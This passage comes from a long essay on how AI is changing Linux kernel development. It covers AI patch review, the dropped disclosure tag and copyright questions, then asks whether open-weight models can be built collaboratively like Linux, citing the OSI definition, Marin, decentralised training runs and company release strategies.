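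He also sees many of these fixes as useful. He prefers to get them during the merge window, and he hoped the huge window for 7.4 meant that AI fixes were becoming an ordinary part of development. A week after it closed, he wrote about BPF, the part of the kernel that lets people run small, restricted programs inside it. Its lead developer, Alexei Starovoitov, had told him that fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Torvalds wrote that this "sounds lovely if true", that most other areas had not reached that point, and that the situation might be starting to improve.

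If Starovoitov is right, the backlog of BPF bugs is shrinking. AI tools may have already found most of the old bugs they can find, but a better model might find more. Stoakes cut back his reviewing in the same week, so any drop in workload had not reached memory management.

### AI as a reviewer

AI can also do some of the reviewing. In the example above, a tool that removed 30 of the 40 poor patches before anyone read them would leave 50, and the reviewer would accept about 32 good ones instead of 20. This only works if the tool rarely rejects good patches.

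The kernel's main AI review tool is Sashiko, by Roman Gushchin of Google. It automatically reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and some others, using instructions that Chris Mason of Meta originally wrote for AI reviewers. LWN's *The Sashiko patch-review system* reports that Gushchin tested it on 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed and developers had since fixed. Using Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of them.

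The test shows that Sashiko can catch many bugs that people overlook, as a second reviewer should, but it does not show that Sashiko is better than people at reviewing. Every bug in the test had already got past human reviewers, so their score had to be zero. The test included no bugs that reviewers had caught before the patches went in, so it cannot show how many of those Sashiko would have missed.

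The 53% figure also excludes false alarms. In *False positive identification rate* (2026), an LWN reader called iabervon pointed out that developers might introduce new bugs while trying to address mistaken review comments. A tool that caught half the bugs but caused twice as many would make the code worse.

Linux 7.0 was the first version for which AI reviewed every networking patch. In *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)*, Kicinski estimated from a look at internal graphs that about 13% of the reviews were completely wrong or not worth reporting. He thought AI caught many real problems, especially in error-handling code, which people seldom test. The 13% is for networking's own system, where maintainers try to screen the reviews first, so we can't combine it with Sashiko's 53%.

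AI review also made more work for authors. The average series of networking patches went through 2.24 versions before acceptance, up from 1.96. This is partly because the AI looks for problems in a somewhat random order, so an author who fixes everything in the first review may get a different list in the second. Sashiko's reviews also included old bugs in the code around a patch. In April Gushchin was working on moving these to a database for maintainers (Kicinski (2026), in *Networking deletions for 7.1*).

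Kicinski mainly worried that people would review less if they thought a machine had already done it. The share of networking patches reviewed by someone from another company fell by 2% in that cycle, though he couldn't say whether AI was the reason. Across the whole kernel, the share of patches with a Reviewed-by line fell from 56% to 54%, too small a change to mean much.

*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the kernel's networking subsystem now runs several leading models on each patch to weed out invented problems, and has a budget for Meta's AI resources. Using several models should help when they make different mistakes. But Kicinski was already using these models when he called the maintainers overwhelmed, and he warned that they "can only do so much".

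### The rise and fall of the disclosure rule

The Maintainers Summit agreed on rules for AI in December 2025, and Sasha Levin wrote them up in *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation* (2025). A person has to sign off on every patch and take responsibility for it, and at first authors also had to name the AI tool they used in an Assisted-by line. In July 2026 Christian Brauner shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (for large language model). He argued in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) that naming products gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little information.

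Some maintainers wanted to go further than disclosure. In April David Hildenbrand proposed telling contributors that AI-generated content was not wanted in the memory-management documentation. GCC, the GNU compiler, banned significant AI-generated changes. Torvalds ruled out such a policy for the kernel in July, after an argument about Sashiko's reviews. He wrote that Linux was "not one of those anti-AI projects" and that people who disagreed could fork it or leave. He called AI a tool like any other, and "clearly a useful one" (Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*).

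The disclosure rule still applied, but it worked badly. Some contributors didn't know about it, and others ignored it. Maintainers couldn't enforce it because contributors could deny using AI and nobody could prove otherwise. The rule was also unclear about how much AI help had to be disclosed, and its tag didn't distinguish people who submitted unchecked AI output from those who checked every line.

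In October the Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the tag. Maintainers still want to know how an author made a patch, but the author can explain this in the covering message. Some reviewers had said this was all they needed, since they used the information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently. But Git's permanent history does not normally include covering messages, so anyone who later wants to know whether AI-written patches cause more bugs will have to search the mailing lists. The tag would not have settled that question either, because people who disclose their use of AI are probably more careful than those who don't.

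OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026) reports that the developer Laurent Pinchart objected when Levin posted the change. Pinchart accepted that some people would always cheat, but thought the project should still state what it expected of contributors. Torvalds replied, "I don't understand this whole idiotic concept of 'don't use AI for X'." By that logic, he wrote, the project should also forbid compilers, so that developers could prove their competence by writing in the processor's own language. He wanted people to do their best and understand what they were doing, whatever tools they used.

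The comparison with compilers is weaker than Torvalds suggests. A compiler follows fixed rules and almost always preserves the meaning of the code, while an AI model may misinterpret a request and produce plausible but wrong code. His reply also answers a ban on AI better than it answers a request for disclosure. His practical argument is stronger, because careful people would follow a disclosure rule and careless people would ignore it, leaving reviewers with the least information about the patches that worry them most. Several prominent maintainers backed the change, though nobody had merged it by 16 October.

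### Can the GPL protect code that AI wrote?

Dropping the tag also raised a legal worry. The GPL depends on copyright, and American law gives copyright only to human authors. In 2023 guidance, the US Copyright Office said that people who use AI "may claim copyright protection for their own contributions to that work". They can also claim how they selected and arranged the human and AI-written parts, but they must exclude the AI-written parts themselves.

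LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post that is very critical of Torvalds, argues that if nobody records which parts of the kernel came from AI, nobody will be able to claim copyright in it. Companies could then ignore the GPL and sell closed versions.

AI-written patches pose only a limited threat to the kernel's licence, the GPL. People wrote nearly all of the older code, and Git's history shows who wrote it and when. A company that wanted to escape the GPL would have to replace all of that code, not just find some new files without a human author. The US Copyright Office's guidance on AI also covers only registration, which Americans normally need before they can sue. Several of the best-known lawsuits over Linux were in Germany, where authors don't have to register. The threat will grow if AI writes whole new drivers or file systems with little human input, because someone could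 copy those parts without accepting the licence.

A model may reproduce code from its training data that belongs to someone else. A contributor who signs the Developer Certificate of Origin promises that this hasn't happened, but usually has no way to check.

AI could also weaken copyleft even if the law doesn't change. According to LWN's account of the summit, which LPAR quotes, some maintainers worried that companies would use AI to maintain private kernels. Until now, companies have contributed drivers partly because keeping private code up to date takes a lot of work. If AI does that work, a company that uses Linux only on its own servers can keep its improvements private, as the GPL has always allowed.

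### Bug bounties and missing users

Contributions that take little effort to produce have caused more trouble for smaller projects. The curl project began paying people to report vulnerabilities in 2019, and it confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. Then AI made it easy to write reports that looked convincing, and the share of reports that turned out to be real fell from over 15% to under 5%. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments in January 2026.

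Bounties stopped working because AI made it worthwhile to send reports that are probably wrong. A report is worth sending if the prize times the chance of winning it is more than the cost of writing the report. If the prize is $1,000 and a report takes $200 worth of work, the sender needs at least a 20% chance of being right. If AI cuts the cost to $5, a 0.5% chance is enough. On average, 200 such reports would contain one real flaw, and if each took an hour to check, maintainers would spend 200 hours to find it.

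*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), by Miklós Koren and colleagues, models a slower effect. AI agents choose and combine open-source packages for people who never read the documentation, report a bug or interact with the maintainers. This makes open-source code easier to use. But if maintainers earn their living only from direct contact with users, they lose income, fewer people start or share projects, and everyone can end up worse off even though programmers are more productive.

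Suppose a maintainer needs $50,000 a year to continue and earns $1 from each person who visits the project's website. With 80,000 visitors, the maintainer earns enough. If the number of users grows to 120,000 but 90,000 of them rely on agents instead of visiting the site themselves, the maintainer earns only $30,000 and gives up. Something like this happened to Tailwind, a popular tool for designing web pages. Its founder said in January 2026 that more people were using it than ever, but that revenue had fallen by about 80%.

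The model's conclusion depends on its assumption about how maintainers earn money, which does not fit the kernel well. Intel pays its kernel developers to make its processors more valuable, not to attract visitors to a website. A small project with one maintainer and no large corporate user is in much more danger than the kernel.

### Attention and trust

When patches take little effort to write, reviewers' attention becomes scarce, and so do quick ways to tell who deserves it. Writing a long patch used to take weeks, so it showed that the author cared about the problem and probably understood it. Corbet described a newcomer who sent a lot of machine-generated documentation about memory management and then never answered the reviewers' questions. In the past, he wrote, someone who had written that much would at least have tried to defend it.

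Reviewers are therefore relying more on contributors' records. Stoakes refused a large set of changes to a delicate part of the memory code from someone who had never worked on memory management and had sent only two kernel patches that year. In his reply to *mm: introduce ANON_VMA_LAZY for deferred anon_vma creation* (2026), he said that the code read like AI output and that Claude, Anthropic's model, gave the same assessment. A model's guess is poor evidence of authorship, but the contributor's record alone was a good reason for caution. Stoakes suggested that the contributor rebuild trust through discussion and smaller patches.

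Torvalds has also become less welcoming to newcomers, and told the October summit that it was time to make it harder for them to contribute. He had recently started using AI on the kernel, after six months of setting it up on another project. He ends each session with an automated clean-up that takes a couple of hours, which is more work than a free AI account can do. When someone asked whether this would shut out talented beginners, he answered that the project wants only serious developers, and that being serious includes having the resources. Benkler's theory, by contrast, assumed that volunteers already owned the equipment they needed.

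Higher barriers would save reviewers time now, but might leave the kernel with fewer reviewers later. Only about a fifth of the earlier newcomers Corbet studied were still contributing years later, and nobody could have identified them from their first patch. If the project turns away beginners because most of them will send one AI-written patch and disappear, it will also turn away some who would have become reviewers.

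## Can an AI model be built and shared the way Linux is?

An open-weight AI model is about as easy to download as the Linux kernel, but people can't improve it together in the same way. A kernel developer can send a maintainer three changed lines of code, whereas someone who trains a copy of a model further ends up with billions of slightly different numbers and no reliable way to combine them with anyone else's.

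### What is the source code of a model?

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a passage. Training software compares each prediction with the real word, calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of words. The finished weights result from the data and the training code, much as a compiled program results from its source code.

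Rebuilding a model is far harder than recompiling a program. A developer can compile the kernel on an ordinary computer and reliably get the same result. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, even a model's creators find its training hard to repeat.

On the other hand, weights are much easier to change than a compiled program. A hospital can download a model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on its own medical notes. For this, the weights are what the GPL calls the "preferred form" for making changes. But if the hospital wants a version that never learned from pirated textbooks, it needs the original data and code, and enough computers to retrain the model from scratch.

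### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make that possible, the Open Source Initiative requires developers to release three things:

- **Parameters:** the weights, on terms that the OSI approves.
- **Code:** everything used to process the data and to train and run the model.
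- **Data information:** enough detail for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

The rule on data is the controversial one, because it doesn't always require developers to release the data itself. They must share whatever data they legally can. For data that is public or for sale, they must say where to get it. They may withhold data such as patients' records, but must describe it in enough detail for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

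The Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that laws often let developers train on data without letting them share it. It says that requiring developers to release every dataset would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and put it at a disadvantage to closed systems. A post on the OSI's own forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, disagrees. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports critics' worry that without fully public data, outsiders can't reproduce a model or check its security.

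The critics are right that a description is a poor substitute for the data. If a model does well in a law exam, only someone who can search its training data can tell whether the questions were in it. But a definition that excluded nearly all medical models would not make hospitals publish their records.

Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, criticised the OSI in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* for using a "one size fits all" approach instead of describing a spectrum. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) describes the definition as useful mainly because it sets out clearly what does not count as open source. Both approaches can be useful, since a buyer may want to know whether a model meets the standard, while a researcher may want to know which pieces are missing.

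In 2024, volunteers tested existing models against the definition. OLMo, from the non-profit Ai2, passed, as did Pythia and three others. BLOOM, which a large group of volunteers built, would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed.

### Degrees of openness in 2026

The table compares some models that people can download or help to train. Its sources are *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (Huxiu, 2026), *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) and *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026). Snowball comes from Marin, a project begun at Stanford University in 2024 that trains its models in public.

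| Model | Weights | Training code | Training data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google) | Released | Withheld | Withheld | Huxiu |
| Covenant-72B | Released, with intermediate versions | Method and settings described | Mostly a public web dataset | Lidin and colleagues |
| Snowball (Marin) | Released | Released | Recipe released, using open datasets | Feuer |
| Pluralis-8B | Split up, so that no participant holds them all | Released | A public web dataset | Avraham and colleagues |

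Like Llama, the leading Chinese models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, were released without their training data. Pluralis-8B is nearly the reverse, because outsiders can see its code and data but its design prevents anyone from obtaining the complete weights.

Models shared without their training data have become more common. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The share of downloads in their sample that were of models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% by 2025. This may be partly because large models that generate text and images have become popular since 2022, when most downloads were of small models that classify or index text.

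### Can two people's changes be merged?

Benkler's first condition for peer production was modularity, meaning that people can make the parts independently. A model's weights meet this condition poorly because the best value for one depends on the others. Suppose a model has two weights, multiplies its input by both, and should turn any input into 4 times that input. One person's training ends with the weights 1 and 4, and another's with 4 and 1. Both models work perfectly, but averaging their weights gives 2.5 and 2.5, which multiplies the input by 6.25 instead of 4.

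A developer can read two conflicting kernel patches and choose between them, but nobody can do this with conflicting changes to a model's weights, because a single weight has no meaning on its own. MacCormack and colleagues found that a change to an average Linux file could affect 7.2% of the files. A similar figure for a model's weights, if somebody could calculate it, would probably be close to 100%.

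In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* (2023), the computer scientist Colin Raffel proposed tools that would let a community keep improving one model instead of repeatedly training new ones from scratch. Contributors would send small updates to the model's weights instead of a whole new copy. Maintainers would test the updates, merge them and keep a history of versions.

One existing technique that could help people build a model together is model merging, which combines the weights of finished models, for example by averaging them. It works best when the models are fine-tuned versions of the same original and their weights are still similar. Merging hasn't become a normal way to build models, though. Merged models made up 3.8% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues sampled from 2023, and 1.3% of those from 2025.

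Adapters have done better. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without altering the original weights. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, thousands of people made adapters for it, often to imitate a particular artistic style. An adapter is a little like a driver kept outside the mainline kernel. Its author doesn't need anyone's approval, but the adapter may stop working properly and need retraining if the original model gets new weights.

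Many large models are divided into "experts", but these are less modular than they sound. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes the design of Marin's largest model, which has 384 experts and uses eight of them, plus two shared ones, for each token (a word or part of a word). Only 23 billion of its 535 billion weights are therefore active at a time. But training adjusts the experts together with the router that chooses between them, so a chemist can't build a better chemistry expert separately and contribute it.

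Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, tried to make the weights themselves modular. They divided a model into blocks and gave each its own training target, so that different computers could train them separately. The assembled model's prediction error was within about 0.04 of an ordinary model's 1.32. The experiment was small, and the gap may be larger in a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

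The ingredients of a model are much more modular than the weights. Marin's pipeline for its latest large training run started with 152 open datasets (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). Someone can improve one of them without coordinating with the people behind the other 151. But most of the text came from a handful of organisations.

### The smallest useful contribution

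A one-line patch can improve the kernel, but changing a single weight in a model is useless, so small contributions to a model have to go into its recipe, which is the data and the code. Marin invites anyone to try a new dataset, design or training method, and records every experiment publicly on the code-sharing website GitHub. Its rules for code changes are similar to the kernel's. Contributors have to explain what a change does and why, and Marin asks them to keep "the evidence and caveats a future reader needs".

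Fixing a faulty data filter might take an afternoon, but the fix doesn't change a model that has already finished training. The contributor may wait months for the next large training run to see any benefit, whereas a kernel fix can reach users in the next stable update. Raymond thought quick results helped keep volunteers interested.

### How does anyone know that a change is an improvement?

Integration is also different because reviewers can't read the weights. They have to run the model and measure what it does. A version that gained three points on a mathematics test might have got worse at Portuguese, and nobody would notice unless they tested its Portuguese too.

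Marin tests changes to the recipe on small models first. Before training the 535-billion-weight model, the team trained a series of models with 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion weights. According to Huxiu, these took about 1% of the computing planned for the large model and revealed an instability that the team could correct in advance. To choose how much of each kind of text to use, Held's team sorted the data into 200 groups by topic and quality. They ran just over 1,000 small experiments with different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would score best.

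The team also publishes its predictions before large runs. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that one model with 129 billion weights finished within 1% of its predicted error. This is good evidence that small experiments can substitute for large ones, at least for overall prediction error. A stranger could therefore support a proposal with a measurement instead of a reputation, but would need computers to run the experiments. A prediction of overall error is also weak evidence of how well a model will perform a particular skill.

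Searchable data also makes the measurements more trustworthy. Held's pipeline removes any document that shares 13 consecutive words with any of the team's tests. Otherwise, a model might do well on the tests because it had memorised the answers. The removed documents contained 13.66 billion tokens in total.

### Who can afford the training run?

Benkler also assumed that contributors already owned the equipment they needed. Kernel developers usually do, but nobody has the equipment to train a large model at home. Huxiu reports that Marin planned its 535-billion run on 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems for about three months. Each system has 72 processors, for a total of 792.

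It takes so many because the calculation is so large. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. With 23 billion active weights and 18.75 trillion tokens, that comes to about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Marin's own estimate was 2.7 × 10²⁴.

The run lasted about 11 weeks, from mid-August to 5 November 2026. If all 792 processors were in use throughout, it would have taken roughly 1.5 million processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour, that would cost about $6 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments.

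Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife donated the computing, so Marin did not pay that bill. Google had donated the computing for earlier models. Open Athena, a non-profit, employs all of Marin's full-time engineers, who numbered ten by September.

Looking after the training itself takes surprisingly few people. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one person kept an earlier run going on most days. By contrast, kernel developers need little equipment but never have enough reviewers. Marin could more easily lose most of its volunteers than a donor, who can stop giving at any time.

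### Volunteers with one big computer

The BigScience workshop, which Hugging Face organised, was the largest attempt to build a model with volunteers. Its members put together a multilingual dataset, ROOTS, and used it to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, which they released in July 2022. More than 1,000 people from over 70 countries took part, according to *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024).

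Volunteers could divide up much of the work on data, such as finding sources in many languages, in the way Benkler described, but BLOOM was trained in a single run on a French public supercomputer. BigScience showed that a very large group can prepare a model together, but the group had no way to keep improving the weights as kernel developers improve Linux. When Osborne and colleagues collected their data in October 2023, only 18 people had committed changes to BLOOM's page on Hugging Face, and that was more than for any other model on the site.

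Marin keeps the recipe in public and reuses it for each new model, which is closer to how Linux works. The results are respectable, but Feuer estimates that Snowball, released in October 2026 with 67 billion weights, is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. He says that the open-source tools for post-training, the work that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant, are immature and that there is very little good public data for it. Other new laboratories buy closed datasets and hire large teams of engineers, but Marin chose to do neither.

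### Training over the internet

Combining many people's computers can also address the shortage of equipment. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early success in which volunteers with consumer hardware completed a training run in 22 days. A standard machine with eight data-centre processors would have needed more than three months. Each volunteer needed permission to join and had a full copy of the model.

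Larger models are harder because processors in a data centre exchange results constantly, over connections up to a thousand times faster than home internet. Four recent projects have dealt with this in different ways. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, so random guessing would get about 25%.

| Model | Weights | Who could contribute | MMLU score |
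|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | Approved partners, with up to 112 processors | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Psyche, the network of Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | Approved partners | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | Anyone whose computer passed the checks | – |

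The scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who built Covenant-72B and tested the other two models the same way. The Consilience score is for a version from its first run, and the project was still under way.

Covenant-72B's contributors each trained their own copy of the model on different text, in rounds:

1. Everyone starts the round with identical weights and trains for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
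2. Each contributor works out how far every weight has moved. Software keeps only the largest changes, 64 out of every 4,096, and stores them in a rough form. This makes the upload over 146 times smaller.
3. A program called a validator tests a sample of the updates by checking whether they improve the model's predictions. It also checks whether an update helps more with the text that the contributor was supposed to use than with other text. If it doesn't, the contributor may have copied someone else's work.
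4. Everyone downloads the best updates, up to 20 of them, and applies the average.

For example, if three contributors start with a weight of 0.500 and finish with 0.520, 0.510 and 0.500, the new value is the average, 0.510. Averaging works here, although it failed in the two-weight example, because the copies train separately for only 20 minutes before they are averaged. The exchange took about 70 seconds, so the processors were busy about 94.5% of the time.

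At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run, averaging about 17 per round. The resulting model was roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which scored 65.6% on the same test after training on nearly twice as much text. That is a real achievement for a group open to anyone with access to eight of Nvidia's most expensive processors, but Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023.

Pluralis-8B is much closer to a project that ordinary volunteers could join. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven stages and gave each computer only one, so that each stage could fit on a consumer graphics card. Text passes through the stages in order, and compression makes the signals between them about 100 times smaller. Over 40 days, 330 computers took part, mostly with consumer cards, and they joined or left more than 1,200 times. With the same processing power, the system did 63% as much training as a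 data centre would have, and the model was almost as good as one trained in the ordinary way.

Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10²² operations to train, estimated at six operations per weight for each token. Marin's 535-billion run took about 100 times as many, so the Pluralis volunteers would need about 11 years to do it at the same speed, or less time with more computers. Avraham and colleagues expect the method to become more efficient in larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the signals between stages but quadruples the computing within each. They haven't yet tested this on a really large model.

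These systems solve Benkler's problem of integration in much the same way as NASA did with its crater markings, by using software to average many similar contributions and throw out the bad ones. But contributors supply only processing power. The organisers choose the data, the design and the goal in advance, so a volunteer who knows Welsh or tax law can't use that knowledge to improve the model. The systems therefore lack Benkler's information gain, which came from people picking the tasks they were suited to.

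These projects are also not always commons. Covenant-72B's weights are free for everyone, but its contributors earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so prices partly guided who took part. Pluralis wants contributors to keep the value of what they make, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a way to stop anyone from copying the complete weights out of the network. In Benkler's table, that would be a common property regime, like a Swiss pasture, rather than an open commons like Linux. It might solve the free-rider problem, but it would do so by taking away the right to fork.

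Prime Intellect has moved away from training models from scratch. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) spread reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, across computers around the world. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) started with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and trained it further on up to 512 processors. Improving somebody else's weights evidently made sense for a company with limited computing power. Prime Intellect had announced no successor to INTELLECT-3 by early June 2026.

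### What people do with released models

Most people who share models on Hugging Face work alone. Of the 348,181 models that Osborne and colleagues examined, 87% had a single contributor. About 89% of the developers had never collaborated on a model there. Around 71% of the models had no downloads, while 1% had 99% of all downloads.

Krishnamurthy also found many tiny teams among open-source programs, so small projects aren't peculiar to AI. But the figures for Hugging Face are more extreme, and even the famous models had few contributors. The figures also leave out some collaboration that happened elsewhere, so BLOOM counts as a project of 18 people even though about a thousand others worked on it.

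People normally change a model by making their own version rather than contributing to the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found versions of versions going on for many generations. In software, by contrast, a separate version, or fork, usually means that developers have disagreed.

Some of these versions are very popular. Many are made by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but 35 at 4 bits. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, which train their own models, accounted for 14% between them.

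The same study shows power spreading out and then starting to concentrate again. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in 2022 or earlier to 37% in 2025, mostly because unaffiliated individuals gained share. In 2025, however, downloads became more concentrated as a few Chinese models quickly became popular. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because automated software can download models that nobody runs. Longpre and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting one download per user per day and, in many comparisons, excluding models more than a year old.

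The groups that repackage models do a similar job to Linux distributors such as Debian. But when Debian's developers find a fault in the kernel, they can send a patch to the mainline, and every other distributor gets the repair. Someone who repackages DeepSeek's weights has nothing comparable to send back. Neither hub study counted how many improvements return to the original model, but 87% of models have a single contributor, which suggests that outsiders don't often contribute to other people's models.

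It is often hard to tell where a model came from. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important piece of information missing or wrong. Kernel developers can look up who wrote and accepted a faulty line, but someone who finds a fault in a model built on a modified version of another may not know which earlier model introduced it, or whom to tell.

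Z.ai's engineers can use the training software that Prime Intellect released with INTELLECT-3 and copy the methods in its technical report, but they can't merge the model's gains into GLM as Torvalds would merge a patch. For now, the parts of a model that developers can improve together are mostly ordinary code or data.

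## Who controls open AI tools and open-weight models?

The programs for training and running AI models are ordinary code, and rival companies maintain many of them together, much as they maintain the kernel. But a single company usually releases an open-weight model already finished, and it alone decides whether there will be another version.

### Tools that competitors share

PyTorch is a library for building and training models. Researchers at Meta started it in 2016, and by 2022 it had thousands of contributors, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022). In September 2022, Meta handed the project to a new foundation inside the Linux Foundation, whose first board Meta shared with AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

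Under the PyTorch Foundation's charter, a board of members oversees how the foundation raises and spends its money. Maintainers make the technical decisions, in a hierarchy that looks a lot like the kernel's. PyTorch says that each module has its own maintainers, core maintainers oversee them, and one lead makes the final decisions. A list that PyTorch (2019) updated in April 2026 names Soumith Chintala, one of the project's creators, as the lead. Chintala announced in November 2025 that he was leaving both Meta and PyTorch, so the list may be out of date.

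In *Igniting Innovation*, Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle (2024) found that after the transfer Meta contributed less and chipmakers contributed more, while app developers and cloud companies changed little. The theory of complements would predict the rise among chipmakers, since a chip that runs PyTorch badly is hard to sell. Chipmakers may also have been more willing to invest once Meta no longer owned the project. But ChatGPT came out two months after the transfer, and the boom that followed gave chipmakers another reason to contribute.

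Another tool, vLLM, runs trained models for many users at once. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in 2023. A model stores intermediate results for every word of a conversation, and earlier programs reserved enough memory for the longest possible answer. vLLM's main idea, taken from operating system kernels, is to assign memory in small blocks as the answer grows. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon et al., 2023) reports that vLLM could handle two to four times as many requests as earlier programs at the same speed.

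The PyTorch Foundation has hosted vLLM since May 2025. Contributors sign the same certificate of origin as kernel developers, and companies such as Red Hat pay staff to work on the project. In January 2026 several leading vLLM developers founded a company, Inferact, and raised $150 million. Inferact could gain a lot of influence by employing so many of the people who know the code best, but it can't take the existing code away from anyone else.

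The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI assistants to use outside tools, such as a calendar or a database. Without a standard, connecting ten assistants to 1,000 tools could take 10,000 separate pieces of software. With a standard, each assistant and each tool needs just one piece, for a total of 1,010. Anthropic released MCP in 2024. By December 2025, developers had made over 10,000 tool connections for it, and competing products such as ChatGPT and Gemini supported it, according to SD Times.

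That month the Linux Foundation (2025) announced the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic contributed MCP, the payments company Block an agent program called goose, and OpenAI AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents. The new foundation's eight top-tier members are these three companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Bloomberg and Cloudflare. It has since announced another 97 members. According to Particle.news' *Industry Heavyweights Launch Agentic AI Foundation Under the Linux Foundation*, technical committees rather than funders set each project's plans. In practice the big AI companies have a kind of veto, because changing a protocol achieves little if the most popular assistants don't support the change.

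These projects copy the kernel's organisation but not its copyleft. PyTorch, vLLM and MCP all have permissive licences, so a company may sell a closed version of any of them.

### Why companies release weights

In July 2024, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama would not undercut the company's income because Meta did not sell access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology, the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones. A good free model complemented Meta's advertising business.

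Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, had different reasons for releasing its weights. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, so the company released the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. Moonshot was also short of processors. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers that Moonshot had to turn away.

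Free weights can also help a company set a standard. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that Alibaba counts more than 300,000 models derived from its Qwen family. People who already build on Qwen are likely customers for Alibaba's cloud services. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, stressed recruitment in a 2024 interview, saying that engineers gain respect when they publish their work and that this makes the company attractive to them.

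China's government encourages open-source AI, up to a point. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* took a speech by Xi Jinping in July 2026 as a clear commitment to it. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) pointed out that the speech also called for security and control, and argued that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

### Why they stop

These reasons get weaker when a company wants to sell the model itself. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, but in July Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta's next model family, Muse Spark, began in 2026 as a closed product.

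Meta then partly changed course again. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reports that in August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion weights, under the permissive Apache licence. In October it announced Muse Wonder, its best model, but kept it closed. Alexandr Wang of Meta cited security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Days later, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, as described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

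In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) writes that the model Meta released openly was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta had already published version 1.3, so it was giving away a model it had surpassed twice. Meta loses few sales this way and still puts pressure on competitors. People who had built products on Llama had no say in these decisions.

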